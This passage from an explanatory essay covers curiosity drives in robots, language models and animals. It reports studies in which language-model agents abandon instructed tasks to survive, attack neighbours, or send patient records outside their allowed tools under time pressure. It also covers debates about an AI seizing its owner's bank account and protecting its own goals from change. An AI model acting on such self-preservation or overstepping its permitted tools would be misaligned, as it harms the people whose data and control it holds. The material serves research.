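By the end of training, there was no sign that curiosity interfered with following commands. The curious robots reached their goals quickly and accurately, and they did slightly better on new commands than robots without curiosity did after twice as much practice. Their success rate on practised commands was about 100%, according to the preprint.

This evidence is stronger because a trial ends as soon as the robot succeeds. The robot can earn curiosity reward on every step, so too strong a drive would give it a reason to delay obeying and explore for all 30 steps, much as the curious Pong agents prolonged their rallies. The trained robots didn't do this. One likely reason is that belief revisions shrink as the forward model improves, so waiting earns less curiosity reward.

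But because of the same rule, the experiment did not test what a robot would do with time left after finishing its task, so the household robot that tidies the room and then spends the evening at the drawer would have passed.

A robot that fails a command may have misunderstood the words rather than followed its curiosity instead. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of "watch magenta pillar" and "be near green pole". Nine of ten robots learned the swap at first, then got worse at it, and later recovered. While they were doing worse, they were applying the ordinary meanings of the words too widely, like a child who says "goed" after having said "went". Final success on the two swapped commands averaged 51% and ranged from 5% to 90% between robots.

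Someone could now test directly for leftover curiosity, because the public dataset *Robotic agents for "Curiosity-driven development of language"* includes code and trained network weights for many of the robots. An experimenter could leave the command voice silent, put an unfamiliar object next to a familiar one, and see which the robot approaches. The comparison should be with a robot that reached the same success rate without curiosity. If the curious robot went to the new object more often, its training would have left a preference for novelty that can't be inferred from the command.

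### Curiosity bonuses for models that reason

Developers have started using similar bonuses to train language models to reason. In the usual method, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Models trained this way tend to settle on a few ways of solving problems early in training and stop trying others. Developers add a bonus for unusual solutions to try to prevent this.

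It is hard to define what makes a page of reasoning unusual. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried counting how often each kind of solution came up, but their method put most solutions in the same few groups. *ExTra* (2026) converts solutions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how far apart those lists are. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures how unlikely a solution is under a frozen earlier copy of the model, and gives the bonus only if the answer is correct. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists as an open question whether such measures reliably capture meaningful novelty.

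Dai and colleagues settled on the model's own surprise. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. The surprise of a solution is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens the model actually wrote, so it is high when the model has written something it considered unlikely. The reward is then

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × surprise)

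where r is the reward for correctness, α scales the surprise, κ sets a cap on the bonus, and ω is a weight that falls during training. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, ω and α are both 1, and κ is 2, so that the bonus can't exceed 0.5. Four solutions to the same problem might then earn:

| | Familiar solution (surprise 0.2) | Unusual solution (surprise 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.2 | 1.5 |
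| Wrong | −0.8 | −0.5 |

Training compares each solution's score with the group average, here 0.35, and makes solutions above it more likely and those below it less likely. The probability rises most for the unusual right answer and falls most for the confident mistake. Because of the cap, a wrong answer can't score higher than a right one, however unusual it is.

The researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with four sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose from 48.2% to 50.6%. The gain was larger when the model had 16 attempts at each problem. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, the share the model solved at least once rose from 41.9% to 48.5%.

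The timing of the bonus mattered a great deal:

| Weight on the bonus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant throughout | 48.2% |
| Falling in a straight line | 48.7% |
| Falling along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
| High at first, then dropped abruptly | 50.6% |

A curiosity bonus that never faded gave no average gain. These are single figures for one small model, so the order of the middle rows may not mean much. Still, a fading bonus also did better than a fixed one in the Atari results.

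### What the bonus leaves behind

When people use a model trained with a novelty bonus, the bonus is usually gone, so any remaining effect must come from habits the model has learned. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) is an exception, because its bonus can also steer which answers a finished model produces.

Researchers have measured some of these habits. Dai and colleagues found that during ordinary training their model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, whereas with the surprise bonus it stayed more confident when it was right. This effect is lasting and welcome, but it isn't curiosity.

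In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) applied random network distillation, the novelty bonus that had helped in Montezuma's Revenge, to a language model's internal activity while it solved mathematics problems. When they gave the bonus for every solution, training became unstable because the model could get reward by writing novel nonsense. They then gave it only for correct solutions, with a fixed weight. The resulting models wrote more varied text but did slightly worse at mathematics than models trained without the bonus. They also scored below their starting models on a set of tests covering general knowledge, logic and following instructions.

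The drops were modest, but they matter because the reward could not have revealed them. A checker for mathematics answers measures only mathematics, so it can't detect whether the model is getting worse at something else. A rule that correct answers always earn more than wrong ones likewise protects performance only on the task being checked.

Punjwani and Goldblum addressed this by training two models. The first, the explorer, received the novelty bonus and was never deployed. From its correct solutions, they removed any that were too long or repetitive, chose the shortest remaining one for each problem, and used up to 500 of these to teach the second model, the student. The student then continued training with a reward for correctness alone. With Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 45.6% after ordinary training, 45.1% with the bonus added directly, and 51.8% for a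 student after several rounds of this procedure, all with the same number of reinforcement learning steps. The student also avoided the losses in general ability.

This resembles the world-model design in which an exploration head and a task head share knowledge but not rewards. The student doesn't receive the bonus, but it still learns some of what the explorer learned. Over four rounds, the variety of the student's solution strategies rose until it nearly matched the explorers', though the student didn't pick up their more varied wording. This variety was useful, but a less useful habit could also pass through the filter if it appeared in short, correct solutions.

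Neither study tested whether the trained model seeks novelty when it doesn't help. A model that earned a bonus for unusual proofs might have learned to look for new ideas or just to reword old ones, since a reward doesn't determine what a network learns to pursue. To test for novelty-seeking, a researcher could give a trained model a simple task, put an interesting but irrelevant file in the same folder, and count how often the model opens it. Repeating the test on a copy trained without the bonus would show how much of this behavior the bonus had caused.

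### Agents with no drive module

Most agents built on language models have had no such bonus and contain no drive module. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* describes the usual design, in which a program runs the same model in a loop and gives it the user's prompt, the latest observation and a summary of earlier steps at each turn. Nothing in the loop scores situations by a standard of its own, so these agents have no stored need that could be inspected, unlike agents in Mikeda and Goertzel's design. If they explore or protect themselves anyway, the same behavior in an agent with a drive is weak evidence that the drive caused it.

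In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple creatures compete for food on a grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. In most of the experiments, the agents had no goal. Without any curiosity reward, agents running on GPT-4o kept exploring after they had plenty of energy, while those running on GPT-4.1-mini settled near the food.

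In the best-known experiment, the agents' task was to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The way was safe in one version but crossed a poisoned area in the other, where the prompt warned "if you step on a poison zone, you will die soon". The table shows how often each model complied. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025 and are now well behind the leading ones.

| Model | Safe route | Poisoned route |
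|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |

Four models mostly abandoned the task when it was deadly, although one of them, GPT-4o-mini, also failed half the time on the safe route. The percentages are all consistent with six runs per model in each condition, so the result for any single model is shaky. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that survival instincts can override explicit instructions. They also note that the larger models kept to the task, which is some reason to doubt that the behaviour will grow with ability.

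A second experiment put two agents that were close to starvation side by side with no food. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in 83% of runs and the two Gemini models did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave away some of its energy.

### Imitation, wording or a wish to survive

Masumori and Ikegami trace all this behavior to the training data. People often write about staying alive, and a model that learns to predict their writing learns to continue a story about a starving creature as a person would. This seems likely to explain much of the behavior, because the prompt describes energy, death and killing, and in the starvation experiment it gives the agent no purpose except those the story suggests.

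If the explanation is right, changing the story should change the behaviour, and sometimes it did. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attacks fell from 83% of runs to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to none. Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in half its runs. A tendency that one sentence mostly removes looks more like a role the model was playing than a built-in drive, which would keep scoring situations in the same way whatever the prompt. The researchers instead take GPT-4o's change as a sign that its aggression reflects a real survival instinct, which weakens when only a game is at stake. The difference between a role and a drive may not matter much to an agent's neighbours, who can be killed either way, but a designer could fix a role by rewriting the prompt.

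The treasure experiment also doesn't separate a motive to survive from a motive to complete the task. An agent that cared only about the task would have had a reason to avoid the poison if it took "you will die soon" to mean before it reached the treasure. Even the models that always complied advanced only about half as far north on the poisoned map as on the safe one, which may mean that they died on the way. Researchers could separate the two motives by telling the agent that the poison acts only after it has picked up the treasure, and that the task will then count as complete. An agent that still refused would be giving up the task to survive. Another version could replace "die" with "the run ends" to test how much of the refusal depends on the wording.

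### Shortcuts more than self-preservation

In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models in more realistic settings. Language models wrote the scenarios, and another, GPT-4o, judged the results. Each scenario gives the agent an ordinary job, some tools and a safe way to do the work. Nobody asks for anything harmful, but something in the situation makes a harmful option tempting. In one, an agent summarising patient records has fallen behind as ambulances arrive at a hospital, and it has a tool that would send the records to an outside service for faster processing.

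On average, the agents took a harmful action in 20.9% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 10.7% for Claude 4.5 to 25.6% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model. The test also covered GPT, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek models. All the models tested, too, are no longer the leading ones.

The researchers sorted the scenarios by motive, including seeking power, avoiding oversight and resisting shutdown. The labels describe the pressure in each scenario, so a harmful action in a shutdown scenario doesn't prove that the agent wanted to stay on. The rate of harmful actions was fairly low (15.8%) in scenarios that threatened a shutdown or restrictions, and highest (26.0%) in those that offered a shortcut. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models specifically not to resist shutdown. If so, the low rate doesn't show how the models would have behaved without that training.

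The researchers read through 20 of the failures and found that in 16 the agent had recognised the competing values but put something like speed or convenience ahead of safety. In the hospital example, the agent sends the records out because of the time pressure. It is pursuing its task too hard, and no second goal is needed to explain what it does.

Wording also made some difference. In tests on 400 scenarios, GPT-4.1 took harmful actions in 21.25% of cases when told that its situation was real and 18.75% when told that it was simulated, a gap that could easily be chance. Personas had a clearer effect, with the rate rising to 25.75% when the agent was described as tolerant of risk and falling to 17% when it was described as averse to risk. So a harmless-sounding line about character, which a user might never see, can shift how an agent does its job about as much as many people would expect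 from a built-in drive. But the persona didn't account for most of the harmful behaviour, since even with the most cautious personas the agent took a harmful action in about one scenario in six.

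## Experiments on curiosity in people and animals

People have built-in drives such as hunger and curiosity and also take on goals from parents, teachers and employers, so writers on AI drives often cite humans as an example. Byrnes draws on human hunger, pain and curiosity to criticise LeCun's design, while others regard human curiosity as just one way a mind could come to explore. Researchers can't compare a monkey with an identical one that lacks curiosity, but they can offer it information it has no use for and measure what it gives up to get it.

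### Water for early news

In *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015) had rhesus monkeys choose between gambles on a screen. Coloured columns showed how much water the monkey could win from each gamble. After some gambles the monkey saw straight away whether it had won, and after others it had to wait to find out. The water came at the same time in both cases, and the monkey couldn't change the result.

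In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009), two monkeys could get early information about their rewards without giving up any water. One chose it about 80% of the time and the other nearly 100%. In the 2015 experiment, according to the University of Rochester, monkeys still picked the gamble with early information when it offered up to 25% less water. A monkey that prefers 75 units of water with the information to 100 units without it values the information at 25 units of water or more.

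Mice also give up water for information they can't use, as Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023) found in *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*. Pigeons can sacrifice far more. Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall reported in 2010 that pigeons preferred a 20% chance of food with an early signal to a 50% chance without one, which meant giving up 60% of the food they could expect.

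These animals clearly fail the cost test, but they may not be choosing out of a desire for knowledge. The news was always about food or water, so the animals could come to like the signal of a win itself, or they could enjoy looking forward to the prize. The Rochester monkeys were keener on early news when more water was at stake. Learning the outcome of a gamble with even odds resolves one bit of uncertainty whatever the prize, so a drive that depended only on the number of bits wouldn't produce this pattern.

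Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019), in *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, separated the desire to reduce uncertainty from the desire to savour good news in 257 people. Each participant received the prizes from two lotteries but could find out only one of them in advance. Someone who wants to reduce uncertainty should ask about the less predictable lottery, while someone who wants to savour good news should ask about the one likely to pay more. People differed markedly in how much each motive influenced them. Two identically trained monkeys also differed in *Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand*, with one responding more to uncertainty and the other more to the expected reward.

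Whatever their motive, the monkeys gave up reward to see results that couldn't help them predict later ones, because each gamble was random. Orseau's ideal information-seeker would gain nothing from seeing these results once it knew the odds. Benjamin Hayden, one of the researchers, said that the monkeys did the task repeatedly and never got bored.

A game that gives no food or water is a better test of curiosity itself. In Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues' *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (2026), Japanese macaques pressed buttons that made puppets appear on a touchscreen, with no reward for playing. When the monkeys could perceive how unpredictably the puppets moved, their choices shifted towards the moderately unpredictable button, over a more predictable one in one experiment and a less predictable one in the other. An agent with this preference would probably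 stop watching a television that showed pure noise.

### Shocks for an answer

People will risk discomfort to satisfy their curiosity. In *The Pandora Effect*, Hsee and Ruan (2016) left students alone with pens supposedly from an earlier experiment. Some of the pens gave an electric shock when clicked. The researchers told 27 students exactly which pens would shock them, and told another 27 only that some would. The uninformed students clicked more pens and received more shocks, even though the informed students could have clicked the safe pens without risk. Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* reports that participants clicked 42% of the pens when the result was uncertain and 14% when it was certain.

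Satisfying their curiosity didn't make people happier. Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* reports that those who faced uncertainty and acted to resolve it felt worse afterwards than those who had known what to expect. According to Medical Xpress (2016), participants clicked less and felt happier when Hsee and Ruan first asked them to predict how they would feel. So at least part of the behaviour came from not thinking ahead. An agent that plans its actions might therefore resist this kind of temptation better, unless its planner counts information as a reward.

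Boredom is another possible explanation, since the students had little else to do. The evidence from other shock experiments is mixed. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, people who could choose between different types of shock showed no clear preference for the unpredictable one. However, most tried all the types, and many said afterwards that they had been curious.

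In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) compared curiosity with hunger. Participants who hadn't eaten for at least two hours watched videos of magic tricks and looked at pictures of food. After each one, they rated how much they wanted to know the secret or eat the food. A wheel of fortune then showed their chance of winning, from one in six to five in six, and they chose whether to gamble. If they gambled and won, they might receive the secret or the food after the experiment. If they gambled and lost, they could expect more electric shock. The researchers had set the shock level for each person to be uncomfortable but not painful.

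In the initial experiment, with 32 people, curiosity and hunger had almost the same effect. In the statistical model, each unit increase in rating multiplied the odds of accepting the gamble by about 3.2 for magic tricks and 3.1 for food. A follow-up with 29 people found no sign that curiosity made them misjudge their chances, so they seem to have understood the risk and accepted it. Among 61 people in a brain scanner, food had the stronger effect, perhaps because they had waited longer and were hungrier. Everyone gambled less readily as the chance of a shock rose, so they were weighing curiosity or hunger against the risk.

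The risk was milder than it sounds, because nobody received a shock during or after the task. But in the later experiments, 89% of participants rated their expectation of a shock at 3 or more out of 5. Wanting to know the secret of a magic trick is also hard to explain as savouring a coming prize, since the answer is the only prize.

The scans suggest how the brain might make such trade-offs. The striatum, a region involved in reward, was more active when people accepted a gamble, whether the prize was food or an answer. This evidence is correlational, but it fits the work on monkeys. Hayden describes a monkey's choice as depending on the sum of what it might win and the value of finding out, which is close to the engineers' formula for total reward. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports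 the same principles in human and monkey choices.

### Drives that were once useful

Natural selection probably favoured curiosity because exploring was usually useful, but an animal may explore without checking whether it will be useful this time. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (2008), Wittmann, Daw and colleagues had people choose between options whose familiarity was unrelated to their rewards. Novelty still influenced the choices. Wittmann and colleagues think the brain uses novelty as a rough substitute for uncertainty. This is often sensible, because an untried option may turn out to be valuable, but it misled people in this experiment.

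A fixed novelty bonus in an AI agent could go wrong in the same way. The human and animal experiments are good evidence that a drive can arise because it is useful and still leave a person or animal worse off when it isn't. They are much weaker evidence about how often this will happen in machines, because an engineer can weaken or remove a drive in an AI agent but not in a monkey.

None of these experiments tested whether curiosity leads to power-seeking. The subjects gave up some water or risked a shock, but they couldn't gather resources or stop the experimenter from ending the session. People also have social motives that limit what they do out of curiosity. A student who would click a strange pen might not open somebody else's letters. A robot with the student's curiosity but not the student's respect for privacy could behave very differently.

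### Paying people for what they enjoy

In the engineers' formula, adding a task reward leaves the intrinsic reward unchanged, but this may not be true of people. In *Effects of Externally Mediated Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1971), Edward Deci had 24 students solve block puzzles in three sessions. He paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved, but only in the second session. In each session he left the room for eight minutes, and an observer timed what the students did while they were free to read magazines or continue with the puzzles.

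From the first session to the last, the free time the paid students spent on puzzles fell from about 248 seconds to 199, while the unpaid students' time rose from about 214 seconds to 242. The difference was suggestive but didn't reach the usual level of statistical significance. In another of Deci's experiments, praise helped maintain students' interest.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) found a clearer effect in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*. They chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some children agreed to draw in return for a "Good Player" certificate, some received the same certificate as a surprise, and some got nothing. One to two weeks later, the researchers recorded how much of their free play the children spent drawing:

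| Certificate | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Promised in advance | 8.6% |
| Given as a surprise | 18.1% |
| None | 16.7% |

The surprise certificate did not reduce children's interest in drawing, so the loss of interest came from agreeing to draw for a certificate, not from receiving one. Lepper and colleagues suggested that the children who had agreed to this came to see drawing as something they did for a reward.

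Researchers have since argued about how general this effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) reviewed 96 experiments and concluded that rewards don't usually reduce interest, except when people are promised a prize simply for doing a task. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) reviewed 128 experiments and found that rewards reduced interest in a wider range of cases. In their analysis, promised prizes and payments reduced how much people later did the activity in their free time. The reduction was about 0.4 standard deviations when people were rewarded for taking part, and about 0.3 when the reward depended on how well they did. Praise increased free-time activity by about 0.3 standard deviations.

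Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce replied in 2001 that rewards can increase interest in dull tasks, and that rewards tied closely to performance do no harm or even help. Much of the dispute is about which experiments to combine. Dull tasks belong in the average if the question is whether payment generally reduces motivation, but an experiment can't show people losing interest in something that never interested them. Both sides find harm when people expect a prize just for doing something they already enjoy.

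The standard formula adds a curiosity reward to a task reward, so nothing in it would make a household robot lose its curiosity when its owner started rewarding it for tidying. If the owner later stopped the task reward, the robot would return to the drawer with as much interest as before. The children's response depended on how they understood the promise, so it is a poor guide to how such a robot would behave.

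### People and agents in the same game

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people with artificial agents in a slightly simplified version of Crafter, the survival game in which agents rewarded for control had gathered materials and made tools. The 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes. They learned what the buttons did but had no assigned goal and saw no score. Each agent trained for a million steps, with either one of two curiosity rewards or a reward for earning the game's achievements and staying healthy.

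Adults explored better than the curious agents on every measure. The agents needed more than 100 times as much experience to reach similar performance. The agents rewarded for achievements averaged about as many achievements per game as adults, but this measure is close to what they were rewarded for. Some of the human advantage must come from earlier experience, since 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, a similar game.

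The researchers then used the records of play to calculate the variety of situations each player met, the player's information gain, and the player's empowerment. Players who unlocked more achievements had met more variety and had more empowerment, but they didn't reliably have more information gain. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily throughout. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that designers could reward variety early in an agent's exploration and empowerment later.

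The link between empowerment and achievements doesn't show that the players wanted control. The researchers estimated empowerment from what each player had done. They treated the results of untried actions as random, which counts as low empowerment, and added up the scores for all situations. A player who tried more things in more places would therefore tend to score higher on empowerment and unlock more achievements, even if their only aim was to build a pickaxe.

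Many players set themselves goals like that. Children often talked to themselves as they played, saying things like "I need meat!", and about 21% of their remarks expressed a goal, compared with 10% for adults. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who voiced goals more often also unlocked more achievements per game (correlation 0.8). With so few children this is only a hint, but the curious agents had no comparable way to turn a general drive into a specific goal.

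### Curious infants and curious networks

Francesco Poli and colleagues built a rule from infants' behaviour into neural networks. Their abstract, reprinted by Bownds (2026) in *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*, describes a study of 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months. The infants watched coloured shapes appear on a screen in places that followed learnable patterns. Each infant tended to look away when its rate of learning fell below its own average, according to Infobae's *La curiosidad puede contribuir a organizar la complejidad cerebral* (2026).

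The researchers then trained thousands of networks on 20 tasks. The curious networks changed task when their learning slowed below a threshold, and the others changed at random. Both kinds mastered the training tasks, but the curious networks did better on new ones. When the researchers also penalised long connections, to imitate the constraints on wiring in a brain, the curious networks developed densely connected modules with links between them. Their connection density rose and then fell, as it does in a developing human brain.

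IT之家's *研究发现：好奇心或驱动人类大脑形成复杂结构*, a Chinese news report on the study, quotes Alireza Modirshanechi, who also worked on the comparison of six curiosity drives by Gruaz and colleagues, asking whether the other networks were just slower and would develop the same structure with more training. Poli thinks not, because those networks had already learned the training tasks equally well. Longer training would settle the question. Bownds adds that networks can reproduce some features of a brain without developing the way a brain does.

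Curiosity only determined what these networks practised next. It changed how well they handled new problems but gave them no incentive to abandon a task during the final tests. Modirshanechi sees another use for curiosity in language models, which could ask what a user wants before writing a long answer.

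## Arguments about whether advanced agents need or keep built-in drives

A curiosity rule helped Poli's networks learn, and some writers think any very capable AI would need something similar. Others expect such an AI to explore without valuing discovery. Both sides are mostly arguing about superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, so they rely more on reasoning than on experiments. The answer matters to an AI's owner because an AI that explored only when exploring helped with its task would have no second goal.

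### Calculating what information is worth

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence could do without curiosity, because it could estimate the value of information and investigate when that value was worth the time and resources required. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another online supplement to their book, presents this as a reply to the common argument that any smart AI would give itself some curiosity. According to that argument, an AI that took no delight in discovery would never investigate anything and would miss facts it needed.

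The hard case for an agent without built-in curiosity is information whose use nobody can foresee. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who notices an odd patch of dirt, digs for no particular reason and finds treasure. They argue that this instinct exists because investigating odd things has sometimes been useful, and that an agent could learn the same pattern explicitly. Suppose one odd patch in 1,000 hides something worth 2,000 points. Digging then gains 2 points on average, so even with no theory about this particular patch, the agent digs if the effort loses it 1 point but not if it loses 5.

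An agent that calculates what is worth learning might choose better than a curious one. Human curiosity evolved long before science. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that students often find the mathematics of lightning dull, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor. Curiosity also leads people to spend time on useless puzzle games.

They treat boredom the same way. Suppose a superintelligence wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one forever. An agent with a lasting novelty drive would keep inventing recipes and so eat worse cheesecake.

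This seems right as an answer to the claim that a smart AI *must* value discovery. The ideal planner AIXI already explores without a drive, although poor starting beliefs can make it stop too early. For real agents, the full calculation also takes a lot of computing power. An agent with 20 yes-or-no questions faces over a million possible combinations of answers, and would have to work out what it would do after each. It may do better with a rule of thumb, such as looking at unfamiliar things when that takes little effort. But an agent that understands why it has the rule can drop it when it stops helping, so limited computing power justifies curious behaviour without justifying a terminal goal. Sorg's forgetful bird was different because it couldn't recognise its own limits, so its designers had to build the exploring into its reward.

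Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts about information, probably quite unlike human curiosity. It could then value discovery even though it didn't need to.

### Curiosity during training

Steven Byrnes, who criticised the hunger and curiosity terms in LeCun's design, expects people to write the reward function of an advanced AI by hand. He thinks they will include curiosity because they will find that the AI doesn't learn well without it. He notes that researchers already use curiosity rewards for games like Montezuma's Revenge, and that animals much simpler than humans seem to have the drive.

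Byrnes also thinks built-in curiosity makes the AI less safe. In one of his examples, an AI finds him in a burning house. It cares about his welfare, but it is also very curious about how people behave when they are on fire, so it feels torn about whether to save him. An AI without curiosity could still consider every way of getting him out, because it would want him to survive and know that considering the options helps. Byrnes says he has read extremely boring books for this kind of reason, even though his curiosity pulled him away from them.

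A commenter objected that situations change, and that an AI without curiosity might fail to notice a fire hose. Byrnes compared this to insisting that a chess program needs an innate drive to protect its queen. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself, had no such drive but still learned when the queen was worth protecting. He therefore thinks designers could plausibly switch curiosity off once an AI understands itself well enough to notice when it is missing information.

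So he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares more than it first seems, because they are discussing a finished superintelligence and he is mainly discussing how an AI gets that far. An untrained network can't calculate the value of information because it hasn't yet learned what anything is worth.

Even in training, an agent's need for curiosity depends on what else it can learn from. Burda's maze agents needed it, but most Atari agents didn't, and Tinker's robots could learn without it if they practiced more. Language-model agents mostly have no curiosity module, but they start from a vast amount of text by people who have already done a lot of exploring. Byrnes's prediction is strongest for AI that learns more like a brain, which is the kind he expects to succeed, and much weaker for systems that start from human writing.

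His plan also depends on designers switching curiosity off at the right time. If they do it too early, the AI may stop learning. If they do it too late, the AI may already value discovery for its own sake, and may keep doing so even after they remove the curiosity term from the reward function.

### Cannell's case for empowerment

Jacob Cannell, a blogger and startup founder who has argued with Byrnes at length, goes further in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He argues that almost any long-term goal gives an agent reason to seek control over its future, and that curiosity follows from this because an agent has to learn about itself and the world before it can predict what its actions will do and steer towards anything. He expects intelligent agents to seek surprise first, then seek control, and finally use that control.

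In his exchanges with Byrnes, Cannell described curiosity and empowerment as both necessary and sufficient for creating powerful general AI. He argued that hunger, thirst and similar drives aren't enough because they switch off too quickly, and that rewarding an agent only for points barely works even in Atari games. But he thinks an AI driven only by curiosity and empowerment would be unsafe, because it would seek power for itself.

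Byrnes gave an example of the standard formula of task reward plus intrinsic reward. Alice wants an AI to make her rich, so she rewards it for curiosity and for increases in her bank balance. Cannell called this "pretty obviously disastrous". Once the AI is more capable than people, it could probably best satisfy both rewards by taking control of the account, and it would no longer need Alice. Byrnes agreed, but thought somebody might well try it anyway. Removing curiosity wouldn't make this AI safe, since the reward for increasing the balance would still give it a reason to take over the account.

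Byrnes and Cannell disagreed more about where drives come from. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, which includes Cannell's replies, Byrnes argues that infants can't work out which actions will give them more options, so evolution gave people many specific drives that roughly approximate empowerment, such as a fear of heights. Cannell answers that a general learning signal can do most of what these drives do. In his account, infants learn to control their limbs, then discover that their parents' beliefs and moods also affect what happens, and try to control those too. He thinks the desire for status develops from this. Byrnes thinks it is at least partly innate, because some people care about status much more than others and genes seem to explain some of the difference.

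For AI designers, the dispute is about how much they would need to specify. Byrnes worries that curiosity on its own has no direction, so an AI might ignore the rest of the world and spend forever studying the colours of pebbles or running a simple program whose patterns keep getting more complicated. He thinks it would also need a drive to pay attention to people. Cannell accepts that curiosity has such problems but thinks empowerment avoids them, because patterns that an agent generates internally give it no control over anything else.

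The experiments with simpler agents only partially support Cannell. Ji's Crafter agents gathered materials and made tools, but Gruaz's empowerment-seekers explored badly. An agent that explores to gain control later has to predict that learning will increase its control, and Cannell acknowledges that this probably requires the agent to have a realistic model of itself.

Treating curiosity and empowerment as one drive can also hide a conflict. Cannell points out that gaining control generally makes the world less surprising, while curiosity often rewards surprise. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026), David Abel proves a related result, that no agent can maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity, which is roughly how much the world influences the agent. This is a reason to measure curiosity and empowerment separately, although plasticity isn't the same as curiosity. The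 proof also doesn't rule out an agent that learns first and takes control later, which is what Cannell predicts.

Cannell's "unavoidable" can also be read in two ways. He may mean that a capable agent will seek knowledge and control because they help with its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with that, and it requires no built-in drive. Or he may mean that designers must reward agents directly for knowledge and control, which is a claim about training and may be true for some training methods but not others.

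### Adding altruism

Cannell's remedy is to build AI that seeks people's empowerment instead of its own. A capable AI will need to model itself and people to predict the future. A selfish design would estimate its own empowerment in each predicted future and choose the future where it is highest, while an altruistic design would do the same with people's empowerment. Cannell thinks the difference is small, so anyone who learns to build the selfish kind will have most of what they need to build the altruistic kind.

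He cites experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant in a small grid world opened doors for another agent and moved out of its way without knowing its goal. But with a shorter planning horizon, the assistant blocked the other agent's path to keep it out of an area with few options.

Byrnes objects that people want power mainly to use it. They spend time and money on friendship, beauty and fun, which often reduces their options. An AI that wanted people to have as many options as possible wouldn't want them to spend time or money this way, and might change them so that they no longer wished to. For example, if it found that automated contracts manage cooperation better than trust does, it might remove people's feelings of trust and friendship.

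Cannell replies that the AI could have a deadline. If it aims to maximise human empowerment in 2048, how people use that power in 2049 won't affect its goal. He would also give it a model of what people enjoy in the short term, and a cautious definition of "humanity" that prevents it from changing people too much. Byrnes accepts that a stable goal with a deadline would avoid this problem. But the other two additions bring back some of the detailed human values that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

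Cannell also warns that nobody could tell a selfish AI from an altruistic one by what it says and does alone, because both would have reasons to be helpful and would gather knowledge and resources at first. If he is right, the tests for a hidden terminal goal would be least reliable for the most capable agents, and researchers would also have to examine their internal workings.

### Would an agent remove its own curiosity?

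Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might choose to replace it with a more efficient calculation. They also argue that an AI without curiosity wouldn't add it, since this would be like a person on a shopping trip taking a drug that made opening car doors delightful. The drug wouldn't help with the shopping, and the person might stand there opening and closing the door.

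Their main argument is that an agent judges a change to itself by its current goals. Suppose an AI wants only to make tiny titanium cubes. It might correctly predict that changing itself to care about happiness would make it happy, and that it would never want to change back. It would still refuse the change, because it would then make fewer cubes.

The same principle protects curiosity in an agent that values discovery for its own sake. Suppose a household robot can redesign itself and values each discovery at *w* points. It has three options, with these expected results over its lifetime:

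| Option | Points for tidying | Discoveries | Total if w = 0 | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
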